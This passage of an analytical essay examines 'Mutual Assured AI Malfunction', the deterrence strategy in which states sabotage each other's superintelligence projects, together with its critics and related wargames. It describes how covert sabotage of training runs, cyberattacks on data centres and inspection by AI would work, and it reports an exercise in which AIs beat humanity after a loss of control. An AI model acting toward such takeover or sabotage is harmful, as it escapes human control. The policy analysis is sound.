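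Schmidt was more consistent two months later at his organisation's AI expo in Washington, where he gave a short version of the paper's argument. Goldman reports that he asked the audience to imagine a competitor about six months behind the United States. If AI progress then accelerated steeply, he said, the competitor would know it could never catch up and would have to consider bombing American data centres. In the same speech he described the drone-based military he would build from scratch, and said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to the American companies that make such systems, many of which were exhibiting at the event.

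Schmidt has argued both for and against releasing AI models openly. According to Fortune's report on the paper, in January 2025 he urged the United States to invest in open-source AI to counter DeepSeek. The paper, however, lists the continued open release of advanced American models among the errors of the hands-off strategy. In his April testimony, Schmidt asked for open-source development with safeguards. That request partly reconciles the two positions but doesn't specify which models would be too dangerous to release.

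By 2026 Schmidt was speaking of China in softer terms, at least on one occasion. In a March interview summarised by The Singju Post (2026), he was still discussing the approach of recursive self-improvement and an urgent race with China in robotics. On 22 October, at a conference in San Francisco, he said that China had narrowed the gap in AI from one or two years to about six months. He added that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. These remarks were reported in China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short item in Chinese from a state-owned newspaper, which had every reason to pick out the friendliest ones. If the report is accurate, Schmidt now thinks the real gap is the same size as the one in his bombing scenario, which would give him a strong reason to prefer dialogue.

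Schmidt also has interests in the matter. He told the House committee that he was investing in fusion energy, and his written testimony urged the government to make fusion a national priority, as his own non-profit had recommended. Companies that build drones and data centres benefit from rivalry with China whether or not anyone seeks a monopoly. These interests may therefore explain his enthusiasm for competition, but they do not explain why he would warn against winning it outright.

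### Wang and the "AI war"

Wang had been even blunter six weeks before the paper appeared. On 21 January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). An accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, described a new kind of arms race in which China had closed a gap of more than a year, and listed five steps towards winning it.

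Wang's proposals were milder than the slogan and did not amount to a Manhattan Project. He wanted the government to train workers, make federal agencies ready for AI by 2027, produce more cheap energy, and regulate AI by its uses while testing the most advanced models. He also wanted it to spend its AI budget differently. He wrote that leading technology firms put about 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. He urged the government to move closer to the industry's pattern, which would also benefit his company, Scale AI, because it supplied data.

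Alexandr Wang testified alongside Schmidt in April. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), he recommended steps that he said the United States had to take "to stay ahead of China". His opening remarks grouped them under four headings, "dominate, unleash, innovate, and promote". He used "dominate" to mean "win on data", chiefly by creating a national AI data reserve and making government data usable for training. A country could do all of that without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. Wang mostly uses "dominance" in this way, as promotional language rather than to mean a strategic monopoly.

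He went further on 1 May, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute (*Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). He said economic and military strength were at stake in the contest with China, and that there might be "some winner-take-all sort of dynamic" because AI systems that improve quickly may go on to improve even faster. The paper's prediction of sabotage rests on the same belief, but Wang used it to argue that America had to win, and he did not mention the paper or its warning.

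Wang explains these views partly through his own experience. He grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents worked as physicists at the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and he credits the Manhattan Project with helping to create the American-led world order. On a trip to China some years ago, he said, every AI company he visited was working on facial recognition and surveillance, and was good at it. He decided that Scale should work for the American military, although some employees left over it. Wang wanted quick deployment with proper testing, and Scale sold services for both. By 2025 the company was building Thunderforge, a system that uses AI agents to help plan military operations, and the US AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale as its first outside evaluator of AI models.

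None of this requires a monopoly, and one can believe that America should be ahead of China but stop short of a bid for total control. Wang has not explained in these appearances where he would stop. His incentives changed when he moved to Meta, since he went from supplying companies that build advanced AI to helping run one. Wang and his co-authors expected that a stalemate under MAIM might postpone superintelligence, and Meta would be among the companies that had to wait. His warnings there about loss of control suggest that he has kept at least that part of the argument.

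## How would deterrence by sabotage work?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters a government from building superintelligence alone by making it expect rivals to disable the project partway through. If this works, the government concludes that it would be wasting its money and does not begin, so rivals have no need to sabotage anything.

Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang think a rough version of deterrence by sabotage will arise by default, because frightened states will prepare to sabotage each other's AI projects. Their proposal is meant to keep those preparations from leading to war.

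### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a sequence of increasingly severe actions that both adversaries understand in advance. The paper's example starts with espionage, in which intelligence services read developers' communications to find out what a rival is building and where. States spy on each other all the time, so a government that discovers the spying learns little except that the other state is interested.

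The next rung is covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders steal a model, or interfere with its training so that the finished system performs worse than its developers intended. The authors cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developers might never suspect an attack. That limits the diplomatic damage, but an unnoticed attack doesn't warn the rival that it has crossed a line. A government that wants to send that warning has to let the rival discover the sabotage.

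*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that MAIM does not depend on attribution, or proof of who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have a point, since a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, whoever is responsible. But they also want states to use the early rungs to signal growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. For that signal to work, the target must at least recognise the damage as deliberate and have a good idea who did it.

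An overt cyberattack deletes code, or shuts down a data centre or the power station that supplies it, and leaves the target in no doubt that it was sabotaged. The attacker is signalling that it finds the project intolerable and will accept a diplomatic crisis to stop it. Most governments would treat the next step, a physical attack on a data centre or its power supply, as an act of war. The paper includes this step but suggests that states would probably not need it. The final step is wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. By then the conflict could escalate like any other war between great powers, up to the use of nuclear weapons.

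Spying on AI projects and disabling them with cyberattacks give a worried government options other than waiting or bombing, so the authors want states to get better at both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### MAIM beside nuclear deterrence

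The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), but Hendrycks does not claim that the two work in the same way. In an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said he used the acronym largely as an allusion and that the two have shared vulnerability in common.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the other's society | To disable the other's AI project |
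| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project produces superintelligence |
| What makes the threat credible | Weapons that would survive a first strike | Rival projects that remain open to sabotage |
| What each side must be able to see | A missile launch and its origin | How close a rival is to a dangerous advance |
| What would undermine it | Effective missile defences, or a way to find submarines | Hidden or heavily protected data centres |
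| What counts as success | No nuclear war, for as long as the weapons exist | No bid for dominance for some years, until inspections can take over |

The biggest difference is in the timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why with a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worth the risk:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. *V*\* is how much victory must be worth before striking makes sense. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If a strike works nine times in ten, it is worthwhile when victory is worth more than about 12. If it works only one time in ten, victory must be worth 910. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make it safe for both sides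 to wait.

A race to AGI has no equivalent of those surviving weapons. In the same model, waiting is dangerous because the loser cannot retaliate if the winner controls its own AI, and suffers too if the winner does not. Under MAIM, the rival threatens sabotage earlier, while it can still carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon.

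A state that sabotages a rival's AI project early has to act on less evidence. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but an AI project on the verge of superintelligence may look, from outside, much like one that is two years away. Sabotage is also a smaller threat than nuclear war. The threat is much more believable, but a state can recover from losing its data centres.

### Why the authors want projects to stay vulnerable

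The authors think a state that tried to protect its project from sabotage would fail, at least for now. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, adding several years, and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would have to cool one of the world's largest computers underground, and would find it extremely hard to make room if they later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the state valued.

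Rock would not keep out spies or hackers either. In the interview, Hendrycks said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at leading American laboratories, and that Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives at home, though he did not accuse them of spying. He argued that a laboratory trying to secure itself against a superpower would have to dismiss many of its best people and put the rest through security clearance, and would fall behind while it did so. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

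The authors would not want a state to shield its project even if it could. Shielding would leave rivals with only the most escalatory options, and rumours of it alone might frighten them into acting early. The authors therefore propose formal understandings in which states agree not to fortify their data centres against attack.

Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. The treaty rests on the reasoning that missile defences would make war more likely, because a country that could shoot down the few enemy missiles left after its own first strike could attack without much fear of retaliation. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty barred both countries from building nationwide missile defences and allowed each two sites with 100 interceptors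 at each site. The two governments halved that allowance in 1974.

The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but also that such an agreement can end. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, either party could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States left in June 2002.

A similar clause might be less of a problem for buried data centres, because a state that gave notice would still need years to dig, and its rivals could watch. Computer security is harder to fit into a treaty because a laboratory can improve it quickly, satellites cannot detect the change, and every company has good reasons to want better security.

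In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks proposes security that would stop terrorists but not superpowers. Specialists grade the protection of AI models on a five-level scale, and he thinks reaching level three or four, which would stop non-state attackers and disloyal employees, matters much more than reaching level five, which would stop the most capable states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies the same requirement that security be strong enough to keep models from non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to monitor and sabotage each other's work. That range may be narrow, and it would shift every time AI improved attack or defence.

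In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They also draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, but they want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that it could ride out an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that hardened its project and raced ahead. The state would spend money on protection that could have gone to research. Refusing to negotiate and fortifying its data centres after repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. Rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably means the more severe steps on the escalation ladder.

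### Keeping the standoff stable

The authors expect that maintaining deterrence will take deliberate effort. They first want each side to know which actions the other would respond to, and how, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

The clearest threshold they offer is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. Engineers could still use AI to write code and run experiments, but rivals would have grounds for sabotage once AIs took over the research entirely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three tests for such a red line: rivals must be able to monitor it, states must communicate it clearly, and it must relate to something they want to prevent. A recursion is clearly something states want to prevent, but it is harder to monitor because a laboratory could hand its research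 over to AI gradually. If two engineers still approve the work of 50,000 AI researchers, an observer might reasonably call the research either assisted or autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. They accept that a red line can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example. They expect governments to start with some ambiguity and reduce it through talks.

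Being specific about capabilities would also help. Hendrycks told Frazier that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would worry superpowers mainly because terrorists might get hold of it, which gives them a reason to cooperate. He thinks sabotage is more likely over abilities that threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, such as designing a working missile defence.

None of this is official US policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, describes the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap, and recommends a public statement of posture backed by a more detailed classified policy. But the proposed strategy is meant to discourage attacks on American AI, by committing the government to responses such as sanctions if anyone stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Theft and sabotage of that kind are the middle rungs of the MAIM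 ladder, so if the United States adopted both policies, it would be threatening to punish acts it reserved the right to commit.

Several of the authors' other measures are meant to limit the damage if deterrence fails. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities so that an attack on the weapons would not automatically kill millions of people. The authors want states to build large AI data centres in remote places for the same reason. Hendrycks adds that the easiest way to stop a data centre may be to disable the power plant beside it, and that this would be much more provocative if the plant also served a city.

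States would also need to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, to avoid disabling a data centre that was only answering customers' questions. Satellite photographs would not be enough, because the same chips can do both jobs. The authors think a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not preparing an attack.

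A person who inspects a rival's code may learn how to copy it, so the paper suggests that an AI could do the inspecting. The AI would read the code and commands on the site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping to its declared limits. In the simplest version, it would answer yes or no, and no secrets would leave the building. The paper calls the idea speculative. It depends on both governments trusting that nobody had tampered with the AI.

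Finally, they mention a joint off-switch, which several states could use together to halt a project. Their proposals thus move from espionage and sabotage, which each state can carry out alone, to inspections and off-switches that states run together. The authors say very little about the switch, including who would hold it and how many states would have to agree before anyone used it.

### Keeping AI away from terrorists

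Deterrence works on governments because retaliation could harm their country. A terrorist group may not care about retaliation, so the authors think the only remedy is to deny it the means to attack. This is the nonproliferation part of their strategy, which they model on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

They start with chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Advanced AI needs thousands of them, they are expensive (Hendrycks put the price at $30,000 or more each), and few companies can make them. The authors also report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks lists measures for keeping track of the chips:

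- ownership records for each chip, and proof that owners have destroyed or disabled obsolete ones
- physical inspections of data centres, with tamper-evident cameras running day and night
- stronger enforcement of export controls, with larger penalties
- security features on the chips themselves, some of which manufacturers could add through a software update

These controls would be less effective if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer chips. They also wouldn't stop someone from stealing a finished model, so the authors want laboratories to guard model weights. For models that the public can use, they want safeguards against misuse, which they compare to the screening DNA-synthesis companies use to refuse orders for known pathogens.

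Anthropic also wants tighter control of chips, but mainly to hold China back. Hendrycks treats holding China back as a separate question, worth considering but not the focus of the paper. He expects Washington and Beijing to cooperate against terrorists because each benefits when the other keeps good records. He points out that the United States has an interest in Russia keeping track of its nuclear material.

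### Competing in other ways

The third part of the strategy is competitiveness. Hendrycks told Frazier that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily or countries to stop competing. He wants them to compete over robots, drones and chips instead of racing to superintelligence. He compares this to the United States and the Soviet Union, which remained rivals after both had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly.

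For the armed forces, this means adopting AI-enabled weapons and bringing AI carefully into command and control. In the economy, the most urgent task is to make advanced chips outside Taiwan. Hendrycks said that Western-allied countries account for more than 90% of the value added in the AI chip supply chain, but that the chain ends in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion or blockade would wipe out the main American advantage. He cited forecasts that gave at least a 20% chance of an invasion this decade. He estimated that China was spending about $50 billion a year on its own chip industry, roughly the total for the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme of 2022. The Center for AI Safety also lists clear legal rules for AI agents and policies to soften the disruption from automation, because it believes a country in political turmoil cannot compete well.

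This part of the plan is in tension with the first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can stop each other's projects partly because the supply chain is fragile, and a country that made its chips at home would be harder to stop. Better military AI could have a similar effect if it improved a country's defences against sabotage. They would probably reply that a state can strengthen its industry considerably without making its largest data centres invulnerable. That seems right, but a rival would have to judge whether a state was only strengthening its industry or also putting those data centres beyond the reach of sabotage.

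### How the standoff would end

The authors expect the standoff to give states a reason to end it, and they do not want states to spend decades ready to attack each other's computers. A government that wants the benefits of more capable AI has a reason to let rivals inspect its projects, since rivals are less likely to attack what they can see and understand. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can rely on verification. They also argue that governments would not build an inspection system without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one.

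The paper's conclusion describes how states would eventually pursue superintelligence. They would go through an intelligence recursion together, slowly and under joint supervision, accepting little risk and negotiating how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier that rivals might tolerate the process under conditions like these, though only "much later on".

That ending closely resembles the "CERN for AI" that *Superintelligence Strategy* covers in only a sentence. The main difference is that a consortium founded today would need its members' trust from the start, whereas states coming out of a MAIM standoff would already have ways to inspect and stop one another. This is a sensible argument for waiting. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says much less about how governments would decide that a recursion was safe enough to begin, and a disagreement on that point could restart the contest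 that MAIM was supposed to end. In March 2025 Hendrycks still put the chance of a catastrophe or an extremely bad outcome at about 50%, down from 80% some years earlier, and said it was nice that there was now "more of a strategy".

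## Would deterrence by sabotage hold?

Rivals would probably try to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, but it is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from making one. Most critics of MAIM accept what Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang write about motives but doubt that a government could spot a dangerous project in time, agree with its rival on what counts as dangerous, or do enough damage to matter. Some also think the threat could cause a war.

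*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 paper by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate and reduces the argument to three claims. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China sabotages, but the logic is the same with the roles swapped.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
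2. China will therefore sabotage American AI, and delay it by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a 70% chance of being true. He gives the second 60% if the first holds, and the third 60% if the first two hold, so the chance that all three are true is about 25%.

From these claims he concludes that the threat or use of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. He distinguishes this descriptive conclusion from the normative one that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this about. Schmidt and his co-authors defend both conclusions. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the document kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to make it come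 true.

The 25% is the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja need the standoff to last for years. However, the second claim counts only sabotage that happens, so it would be false if deterrence worked perfectly and nobody attacked. Delaney recognises that a government expecting sabotage might never openly race, but his multiplication doesn't account for that.

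### Seeing the danger in time

China has good reasons to watch American laboratories, and their present security is weak enough to let it. Delaney thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence would probably take months or years, which is slow enough for Beijing to notice. He is less sure that Chinese leaders would draw the right conclusion. Influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, an American success could catch China working on something else. Even spies who know what a laboratory is doing today can't report what an unprecedented machine will be able to do next year.

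*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gives a similar picture. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and may never be, the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. He also doubts that building AGI would automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, at a cost that made it worth using, and sometimes it would fail. A Chinese government that reasoned this way would have less to fear from an American lead and less reason to attack.

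Delaney adds that nuclear weapons might reassure Beijing. Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead, because a country can keep its command systems off networks hackers could reach. He also considers a more exotic attack by swarms of tiny drones that jam the launch mechanisms, but expects it would still leave the victim with perhaps dozens of usable weapons.

In an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when their AI is only months apart. They also doubted that governments would have the foresight to respond aggressively. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. On foresight, they argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and cyber commands little excuse to prepare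 attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. They expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones. This is a convincing argument that the agencies would prepare, but a president or general secretary would still have to believe the analysts and act on a forecast that many experts dispute.

The evidence available to the analysts is also changing. A bomb programme needs enrichment plants and leaves radioactive traces, whereas AGI needs only compute, electricity and expertise, as *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out. Dozens of sites around the world already have all three. Defenders of MAIM have relied on the size of frontier data centres, since a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide.

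That argument is weaker if progress comes from better methods, which do not show up as new buildings. Delaney accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, though one would surprise him because progress has been fairly steady so far.

An important training run might be hard to spot. Suppose that better methods let a developer train a leading model with 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips could finish the job in 90 days. The largest AI companies run many times that number. From above, the training run would look like any other work in a large commercial data centre, so a foreign government that judged progress by counting buildings could miss the advance.

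Compute would still matter, because a recursion involving thousands of AI researchers would need a great many chips to run them. But a company could use data centres that had been serving customers the week before, and satellite images would not reveal the change. To detect it, a rival would need spies or hackers inside the laboratory, and it could not easily publish their findings to justify an attack.

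### A line both sides can recognise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, argues that MAIM would not work as proposed. MIRI does not object to force as such. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on the work of the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr.

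| Condition | How MAIM does, according to MIRI |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Poorly: general progress also brings AI closer to automating research |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Poorly: even developers struggle to predict what their models will do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Poorly: a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
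| It is able to carry out the threat | Doubtful: sabotage would delay a project but probably not stop it |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Uncertain: small attacks may help to demonstrate resolve for larger ones |
| The threat outweighs what the rival hopes to gain | Doubtful: a delay is minor beside the prospect of world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Mixed: most leaders avoid risk, but fear and ambition may change that |

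Abecassis considers the red line the biggest problem. Hendrycks draws it at fully automated AI research, which Abecassis thinks is the last point at which anyone could react. An acceptable use of AI, such as writing software without supervision, might come very shortly before a decisive one, such as building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. An earlier line is also difficult, because a model trained to write better code will probably be better at AI research too, and its developers cannot say in advance by how much. They can also improve a finished model considerably with further training and better tools, so its test results may be out of date within months.

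Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Schmidt and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The only way out he sees is to threaten unrelated targets, such as ordinary businesses, until the rival opens its laboratories. He calls this unprecedented and notes that states have good reasons to resist that kind of blackmail.

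Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If that proved wrong, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin. They also think a state could use a first, mild act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far, even if nobody had defined the limit beforehand. Delaney supports them with an example from Europe, where no one has specified what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. But Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

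The comparison with a drone over Poland is of limited help, because the drone is unwelcome whatever it does next and both governments know it is there. A new AI model is usually a commercial product that the developer has every right to sell, and the rival may be a customer. Each step towards a recursion would also have other uses, so a government could easily persuade itself, perhaps correctly, that it had crossed no line. Vague threats can still make a government cautious, but they are a poor basis for deciding when to attack a nuclear power.

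Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of AI's benefits. Better methods would be a problem for this version too, because if developers need less compute each year to reach the same result, a limit based on compute has to keep falling and will cover more and more ordinary businesses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that states agree to halt dangerous advances while people keep the safe applications they already have. Such an agreement would still depend on verification, but would not begin with one state threatening another.

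### How much delay sabotage would buy

In a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival sabotage it, because the project ends either way. A government that badly wants superintelligence therefore has little to lose by trying, apart from the money it spends before the attack.

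Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats linked to a recursion could still push a determined rival towards safer methods. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it is weaker than the original paper's claim that a state bidding for monopoly must assume its rivals will stop it.

MIRI objects that sabotage might not do enough damage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice interference, and they could return to a version saved before it began. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are harder to attack all at once because they differ in type and location and are controlled by different companies. An operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power. Abecassis expects missiles and drones to have similar trouble reaching enough of the chips.

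Rapid improvement in training methods would make incomplete damage even less useful. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. If a saboteur destroys a share *f* of a country's AI chips, the country falls behind where it would have been by

*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln 3 years

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 11%, as with Stuxnet | Five to six weeks |
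| 50% | About eight months |
| 90% | About two years |

The rate of progress here is an illustrative assumption. The formula also ignores replacement chips, which would shorten the delay, and the slower research caused by having less compute, which would lengthen it. On these assumptions, a saboteur would have to destroy about 42% of the chips to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's second claim. That share rises if methods improve faster. An attack on a data centre also would not destroy the methods, since engineers can keep copies of their code elsewhere and remember how it works.

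In the earlier calculation, the rival faced an expected harm of 50 if it did nothing, and sabotage had a downside of 10. With a 50% chance of success, sabotage reduced the expected harm by 25. If the chance is only 10%, because the builder has spread its work over many sites or can recover quickly, the reduction is only 5, which is less than the downside. The builder's chance of a controlled monopoly would fall only from 30% to 27%. Neither government would have much reason to change its plans.

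The rival could look for an attack that would bring it smaller losses. If a covert intrusion led to a loss of only 3, it would still be worthwhile at 10%, but it would be little more than a nuisance to the builder. Missiles might succeed half the time, but they would not be worthwhile if the expected loss from war were 60. In general, the methods most likely to stop a project are also the most likely to start a war.

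Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the rival in other ways. Denial is usually more stable. MAIM starts out as denial, but MIRI argues that if sabotage cannot reliably stop a project, the threat has to rest on the last step of the escalation ladder, where states attack targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then rely on punishment and carry all the risks that involves.

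Delaney offers the best defense of MAIM, arguing that sabotage does not have to destroy anything. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to rely on the model for anything important, and without military uses it would be much harder to turn into a decisive advantage. At the other extreme, a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across most of the country and set AI back by years, but no sane government would do this to enforce a rule about training methods.

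### Exercises and models

The evidence from wargames is thin, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which players act out a race between the United States and China, the two sides have often used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. Both kept working, though somewhat more slowly. He describes this as a stable arrangement, though not the one Schmidt and his co-authors want. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but he acknowledges that he had seen only a limited sample.

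In one session of an exercise by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the players imagined a capable Chinese government that considered both American dominance and a loss of control over AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected companies and governments to act. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time, and it had too little compute to offer Washington an attractive bargain. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's compute, but the AIs still won easily. In another version, the humans won easily after a similarly worried American government led an international pause.

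One game proves very little, and the organiser thought China could have played more aggressively. Still, the result suggests that a state in second place has a hard time stopping a race even if its leaders see the danger clearly, which is the situation MAIM is meant for. As a side effect, the strikes gave both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan, because with so many chips destroyed, each month of the island's new production mattered more.

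In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series of exercises, participants played senior American officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to work out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. Officials in a MAIM standoff would face a similar problem, with AI as the possible target instead of the attacker. If an American training run collapsed, they might blame China for an ordinary bug, or miss sabotage that China intended as a warning.

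Formal models are at an early stage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China, much as game theorists once modelled nuclear strategy. Limiting the model to two players keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out Russia, which worries Delaney as well as Hendrycks and Khoja. Russia cannot compete at the frontier of AI, so it would lose little by sabotaging everyone else's work. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

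### Escalation

Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney thinks China would hesitate to end that record by attacking American soil. An attack might also look more serious than China intended, because data centres often serve both the economy and the armed forces. He also lists actions that Schmidt and his co-authors do not dwell on, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables and assassinating leading researchers, which Washington would see as hostile acts.

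American leaders might decide that superintelligence was not worth a world war. Delaney points out that dominance is not a priority for the American public, and that the United States would keep most of what it values in a world it shared with China. A president could present a slowdown as a safety decision without mentioning China's threats. China could help by offering to slow down too, since sabotaging American AI while expanding its own would make retaliation much more likely. But hawks might win the argument in Washington by calling restraint weak. American officials might also think that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and done little afterwards.

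Rehman and his colleagues object to the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state making this threat is defending itself against another state's coercive pursuit of dominance. They attribute the danger of early attacks to the AI race, which they say would frighten governments even if no one had written about MAIM. They think agreed escalation ladders and better communication would reduce that danger.

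They are right that the fear would exist without a doctrine, but announcing one also changes how governments behave. Generals plan for it, agencies build the tools, and officials begin to consider attacks that once seemed unthinkable. The builder could respond with sabotage of its own, such as disabling the rival's hackers or missiles before they could be used. Whether MAIM makes war less likely therefore depends on how much of it governments adopt. If they adopted the threat of sabotage but neglected the talks and inspections, the result could be worse than having no doctrine.

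RAND researchers have since suggested other ways to stabilize the competition. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His plan overlaps with Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy, and both try to make a rival's lead less frightening. They would probably work well if AI progress were gradual. But if the leader could gain a decisive advantage within a year, resilience would have to be very strong, and assurances would be hard to believe. Delaney sees no obvious way for the United States to bind itself in advance, because normal international pressure would no longer work on it. One possibility he mentions is building American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

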